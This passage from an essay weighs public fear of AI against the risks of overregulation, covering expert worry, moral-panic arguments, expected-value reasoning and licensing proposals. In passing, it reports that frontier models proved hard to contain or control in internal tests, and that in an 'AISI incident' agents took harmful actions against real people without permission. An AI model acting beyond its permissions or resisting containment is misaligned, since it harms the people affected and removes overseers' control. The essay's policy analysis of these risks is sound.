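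People who work on the most advanced systems may be more worried. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were reportedly far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

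The academics rated general statements about what AI might do, while the employees were talking about particular models that they had seen and the public hadn't. "Many employees" could mean a small minority, and worried people may be more willing to talk to reporters. Even so, the report suggests that the public isn't frightened only because it doesn't understand the technology, since some of the people who understand it best are frightened too.

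Kahan and Slovic's point about worldviews applies to all of these experts. Building AI may attract people who are optimistic about technology, and AI safety may attract people who expect disaster. A forecaster should take their evidence seriously, but can't treat either group's level of worry as the correct one.

### Panic or precaution?

The New Humanist essay warns that fear of AI could become a moral panic, in which members of an elite turn their private fears into a public emergency and legislators rush through laws that are hard to undo. Its example is a 2024 report that proposed worldwide monitoring of the computing power used to train advanced AI. The investor Peter Thiel called the plan totalitarian. His investments in AI companies give him reasons to oppose regulation, but the report itself had warned that such a system could infringe on civil liberties and entrench authoritarian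 governments.

Calling a fear a panic assumes that it is larger than the danger, and nobody has shown that for AI. But the argument about bad laws doesn't depend on this assumption. Even if the danger is real, a government can respond with surveillance that does little to reduce it and then keep the surveillance for decades. The lasting powers in the Patriot Act make this a reasonable worry.

Fear doesn't always lead to overregulation. According to the essay, four in five Americans supported a 2024 California bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, but industry lobbying helped defeat it. The essay acknowledges that rules can also fail by being too weak.

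The case for strong precaution rests on the size of the possible loss. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, eliminating that risk would be worth $10 billion a year, even though most centuries would pass without an attack. A person who fears such an attack more than a hazard that reliably kills 100 people a year isn't necessarily neglecting probability.

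Delay may also be harder to correct than excessive caution, because officials can lift an unnecessary restriction but can't reverse deaths. Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, told New Humanist that the world had decades to respond to climate change and might not have as long with AI. He, Hinton and colleagues have called for expert agencies "with the authority to act swiftly".

But this reasoning can justify almost anything. A one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a billion people also has an expected annual toll of 1,000 deaths, and no evidence could distinguish odds that small from zero. The argument is persuasive only if there is some reason to think the danger is more than imaginary. The AISI incident is a little evidence of that, because agents took harmful actions against real people without permission, but it didn't show that an agent could or would kill anyone.

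Precaution can also lead to deaths. If advanced AI would lead to a cure for a common cancer, a rule that delayed the cure by a year would cause deaths that nobody would think to blame on it. Sunstein has argued this way against general appeals to precaution, since there are usually risks on both sides. But in *Laws of Fear* he accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, and a destructive AI attack seems to fit that description.

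The two sides may be able to agree on some rules. Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues want the closest scrutiny for the few most powerful systems, while protecting research and low-risk uses. The New Humanist essay calls for rules that are proportionate, open to challenge in court and easy to reverse, and it criticises the European Union's AI Act for requiring periodic reviews but setting no firm expiry date. A licensing law that covered only the most powerful systems and expired after a few years would meet many of both sides' demands. It would also do less harm than a broad, permanent ban if the fear turned out to be exaggerated.
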